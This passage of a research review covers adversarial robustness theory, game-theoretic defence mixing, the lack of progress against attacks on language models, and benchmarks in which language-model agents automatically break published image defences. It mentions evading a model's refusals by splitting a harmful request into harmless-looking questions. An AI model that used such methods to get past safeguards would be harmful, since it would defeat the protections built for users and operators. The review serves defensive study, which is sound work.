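If every cello image were more than 2ε away from every guitar image, a classifier that picked the class with the nearest possible example would never be wrong after a change of up to ε. Crowding each class into a tiny region doesn't guarantee this gap, since the two regions could touch. Even the gap only guarantees that such a classifier exists and gives no way of training it.

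Human vision gives another reason to think that robust classification is possible. If a perturbation is too small to change anyone's answer, and human answers count as correct, then human vision is itself a classifier that is robust to perturbations of that size. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated concentration from samples of data and concluded that it is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. The impossibility results are therefore no reason to give up on more robust classifiers.

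The theorems treat an input as a list of numbers, so they cover sound as well as images. Recorded speech also fills only a tiny fraction of all possible waveforms, so the same reply can be made for audio. One would have to measure whether different sentences are far enough apart at a useful perturbation budget.

### A watermark, a defence or a transferable attack

In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) consider how much computation each side has. They prove that for every classification task that can be learned with limited computation, at least one of three things exists. Each is a contest between two players, Alice and Bob. The symbol ε now means the error rate allowed on ordinary data.

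- **A watermark.** Alice trains an accurate model with a hidden flaw and gives it to Bob with a set of test inputs. Bob can't tell these from ordinary data, and any answers that he can compute within his budget have an error rate above 2ε. Someone with Alice's resources could do better without her model, so Bob's errors reveal that he is using it.
- **An adversarial defence.** Bob trains an accurate model. Alice studies it and sends him a batch of inputs. Bob either keeps his error rate at or below 7ε or raises an alarm, and he doesn't raise one on ordinary data.
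- **A transferable attack.** Alice sends inputs that look like ordinary data but cause an error rate above 2ε in every model that Bob could build within his budget.

The proof sets up a game in which Alice plants watermarks and Bob tries to remove them. Each side has a finite, though huge, number of possible programs, so the game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own. If Bob does well at the equilibrium, he can turn his strategy into a defence. He trains his own model, applies his watermark-removal strategy to each incoming batch, and raises an alarm if the strategy's answers differ too much from the model's. If Alice does well, her test inputs are a watermark if someone with her resources could answer them correctly, and a transferable attack if nobody could.

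The defence in this theorem is weaker than a universal defence in some ways, because Bob may refuse to answer and the attacker has only about the square root of Bob's computation. Głuch and colleagues give a rule of thumb that, against an attacker who can use T operations, about T² operations are enough for a defence whenever one exists under their assumptions. If the attacker needs 10¹² operations, a graphics card that performs 10¹⁵ per second would finish the attack in a thousandth of a second and would need about 32 years for the defence.

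A transferable attack in this sense must do more than fool several recognisers. Fang and colleagues' songs with hidden commands worked on every speech system the researchers tried, but that doesn't make them a transferable attack, because a detector might still learn to notice the added sound.

Głuch and colleagues construct a task that does have a transferable attack. Half of its inputs are encrypted in a form that allows calculations without decryption. The attacker picks inputs close to the boundary between the classes, where the defender is most likely to be wrong, and encrypts them so that the defender can't see that they are unusual. The task allows several correct answers for one input, so it isn't strictly a classification task of the kind the main theorem covers. They also prove that any task with a transferable attack must contain something like cryptography. Nothing suggests that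 a task such as telling a cello from a guitar contains it.

Głuch and colleagues prove that a defence exists for simpler tasks, even against attackers with unlimited computation. Simpler tasks here are those with a lower VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. The defender needs more resources as the VC dimension grows. Głuch and colleagues note that the usual learning guarantees based on VC dimension are of little use for deep networks, because such networks can represent so many different classifiers. The theorem therefore leaves open which of its three outcomes applies to image or speech recognition.

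### The arms race as a game

A defender can gain by being unpredictable. Suppose defence A stops attack 1 in 90% of cases and attack 2 in 20%, and defence B does the reverse. An attacker who knows which defence is running will choose the attack it stops less often, so either defence alone guarantees a success rate of only 20%.

If the defender instead uses A with probability q and B otherwise, the guarantee is the smaller of two numbers:

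$$\min\big(0.9q+0.2(1-q),\;\;0.2q+0.9(1-q)\big)$$

The first rises with q and the second falls, so the minimum is highest where they meet, at q = 0.5.

| | Defence A | Defence B | Even random mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 stopped | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Attack 2 stopped | 20% | 90% | 55% |
| Guarantee against both | 20% | 20% | 55% |
| Attack 3 stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The mix guarantees 55% against an attacker who knows the odds but not the outcome of each draw. If the attacker can submit the same input repeatedly and the defender makes a fresh draw each time, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds rises to 95% after five attempts.

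When attack 3 appears, no mix of A and B stops it, so the guarantee falls to zero. Suppose the defender then develops defence C, which stops attack 3 in 90% of cases and each of the others in 20%. The best mix uses C 44% of the time and A and B 28% each. It guarantees a success rate of just under 40%, which recovers some of the loss but leaves the defender worse off than before attack 3 appeared.

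The defender doesn't always have to choose, because they can run two detectors on every input. A perturbation that gets past both, like those He and colleagues found, is then an attack 3.

Researchers have studied more realistic versions of the game. According to Głuch and colleagues, Pal and Vidal showed in 2020 that fast gradient attacks and randomised smoothing can form an equilibrium in a restricted model where the attacker only adds noise. *Ares* (2022) simulates the attacker and defender as two programs that learn by trial and error. However, an equilibrium applies only to the moves included in the model, and attack researchers invent new ones.

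### Whether each defence only moves the attack

The history of image defences supports the pessimistic view that a defence never removes the problem and only makes attackers change method. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) states that even robustness to small, bounded perturbations remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

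A defence can also make other models easier to attack. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trained 36 image models adversarially and found that adversarial examples made on such models transfer better to other models than those made on ordinary ones. A company that publishes a robust image classifier may therefore help attackers fool its competitors' models. The study covers only images, but Olivier and colleagues found that pretraining made speech attacks transfer, which is a reason to repeat the study for audio.

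The word "only" is too strong, however. The ten RobustBench models that *Auto-ART* tested kept some of their robustness even under the worst norm, and Tramèr and Boneh trained models on both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise, which left an attacker much less to gain by switching between the two. The pessimistic view is strongest for attacks left out of training, where the worst-case results support it.

Large models make the question harder to settle. Rando and colleagues argue that adversarial problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate with language models. A wrong label is easy to count, but judging whether a reply is harmful requires a person or another model, and both make mistakes. Developers also update commercial models without notice, so nobody can repeat a test exactly. Rando and colleagues concede that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but see barely any improvement in the worst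 case.

They also set out opposing views. One is that the field looks stuck because it has moved from toy problems to realistic ones. Another is that preventing harmful replies should be easier than classification, because a model should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas an image classifier has to label guacamole as "guacamole" but never give a cat that label. They answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions.

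Programs can search for attacks more easily in images and sound than in text. Text consists of discrete symbols, which makes gradient searches inefficient, and people still find better attacks on language models than programs do. Pixels and sound samples vary almost continuously, so a gradient search works much as it does on a classifier. A multimodal model may therefore be easier to attack through images or sound than through text.

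### Raising the price of an attack

A more hopeful view is that an imperfect defence is still worth having if it makes attacks resource-intensive, audible or dependent on access that few people have. How much it helps depends on which of these effects it has.

If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success costs c/p on average. Feng and colleagues' attacks on image services cost about 25 cents each in query fees. If a defence halves the success rate from 90% to 45%, the cost per success rises from 28 to 56 cents, which would not deter anyone who expects to gain $100. A defence that forces the perturbation to be loud, as WaveGuard's Mel inversion did, can do much more, because a person who is listening will hear the perturbation however much the attacker spends.

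The main requirement for an attack has often been an expert to design it. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how far an AI agent can replace that expert. Carlini and colleagues gave language-model agents the code of 75 image defences, of which 51 were original research code and 24 came from a course, rewritten to be easy to analyse. For each defence, the agent had to get the code running, make it differentiable, try a single FGSM step, and then extend the attack to many steps. The agent succeeded if it reduced accuracy to below half of the clean level.

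| Agent's model | Research code broken (of 51) | Course exercises broken (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 to 9 | 18 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11 | 13 |

The paper gives two different figures for the older model on research code. An attempt on one defence cost between 51 cents and $3.74, depending on the model.

The newer agent broke 11 of the 51 defences, but most of its 40 failures had little to do with the strength of the defences. In 20 of them, it could not get the defence to run in the required form, so no attack began. In nine more, it could not make the defence differentiable. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, mostly because they kept calling functions that this version lacks. Bad code offers little protection, because a more capable agent or a patient person can get past it.

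These agents ran on models from early 2025 or before, so their success rates are probably out of date. *Claudini* (2026) reports that attacks devised by newer agents outperformed more than 30 existing methods against language models, and recommends this kind of automated search as a minimum test for any defence.

According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), simple programs that need little compute break image defences more reliably than a person could, whereas automated attacks on language models are slow and need a lot of compute, and human experts often do better. *AutoAdvExBench* contains no audio defences, but audio attacks mostly use the same gradient methods as image attacks, so agents could probably automate them in much the same way, although an attack through a loudspeaker would still require a person to be present.

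### Updating the defence after each new attack

Dai and colleagues argue that no single model is likely to withstand every future attack, so a defence should come with a way to update it quickly. They call the simplest version of this continual adaptive robustness.

It is again a game, but one that continues after the model goes into use. Both sides have a list of known attack types that can grow over time. Let L(M, K) be the error rate of model M against the attacks in a set K. At each moment t, the defender has to satisfy

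$$L(M_t,K)\le\begin{cases}\delta_u & \text{if } K \text{ contains an attack that is new to the defender}\\ \delta_k & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An attack counts as new until a short period Δt after the defender learns of it. The limit for new attacks, δ_u, is looser than the limit for known ones, so the defender may at first do worse against a new attack, but must recover within Δt without losing robustness to the old ones. The error rate on clean inputs must stay below a third limit throughout.

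For example, a company might release a model trained against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 noise. Months later, researchers publish an attack that distorts shapes. The company applies the attack to its own training data, updates the model on the resulting examples and releases the new version. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) uses a similar example and proposes what it calls the first dedicated defence for this setting.

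Updating a model to resist a new attack may weaken its resistance to an old one, just as networks that learn a series of tasks often get worse at the earlier ones. Retraining on every known attack avoids this but takes longer as more attacks are discovered.

Dai and colleagues also describe a harder version, called adversarial resilience, in which nobody tells the defender how the new attack works. The defender has to learn from the incoming inputs alone, without correct labels or clean originals. An attacker can then send inputs designed to make the model learn the wrong thing, which is known as poisoning.

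The biggest gap is the time before the defender learns of an attack. Suppose a new attack appears every 100 days and an update takes ten. If researchers publish each attack immediately, the model is exposed 10% of the time. If attackers first use each one secretly for 50 days, the model is exposed 60% of the time, and faster updates can remove at most ten of those percentage points. Dai and colleagues' conditions allow for this by requiring only the looser limit δ_u while the attacker knows something the defender doesn't. But even that limit requires some robustness to unforeseen attacks, and the worst-case figure of 3.3% suggests that current image models would fail unless the limit were very loose.

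For audio, an update would also have to reach devices that run speech recognition themselves. A company can replace the model behind an online speech service in one step, but a recogniser built into a car or smart speaker stays exposed until the device installs the new version.

Automated agents that find new attacks for a few dollars would shorten the time between attacks, leaving defenders less time for each update. Defenders can also run these agents against a model before releasing it, so the attacks they find never have the 50 days of secrecy.
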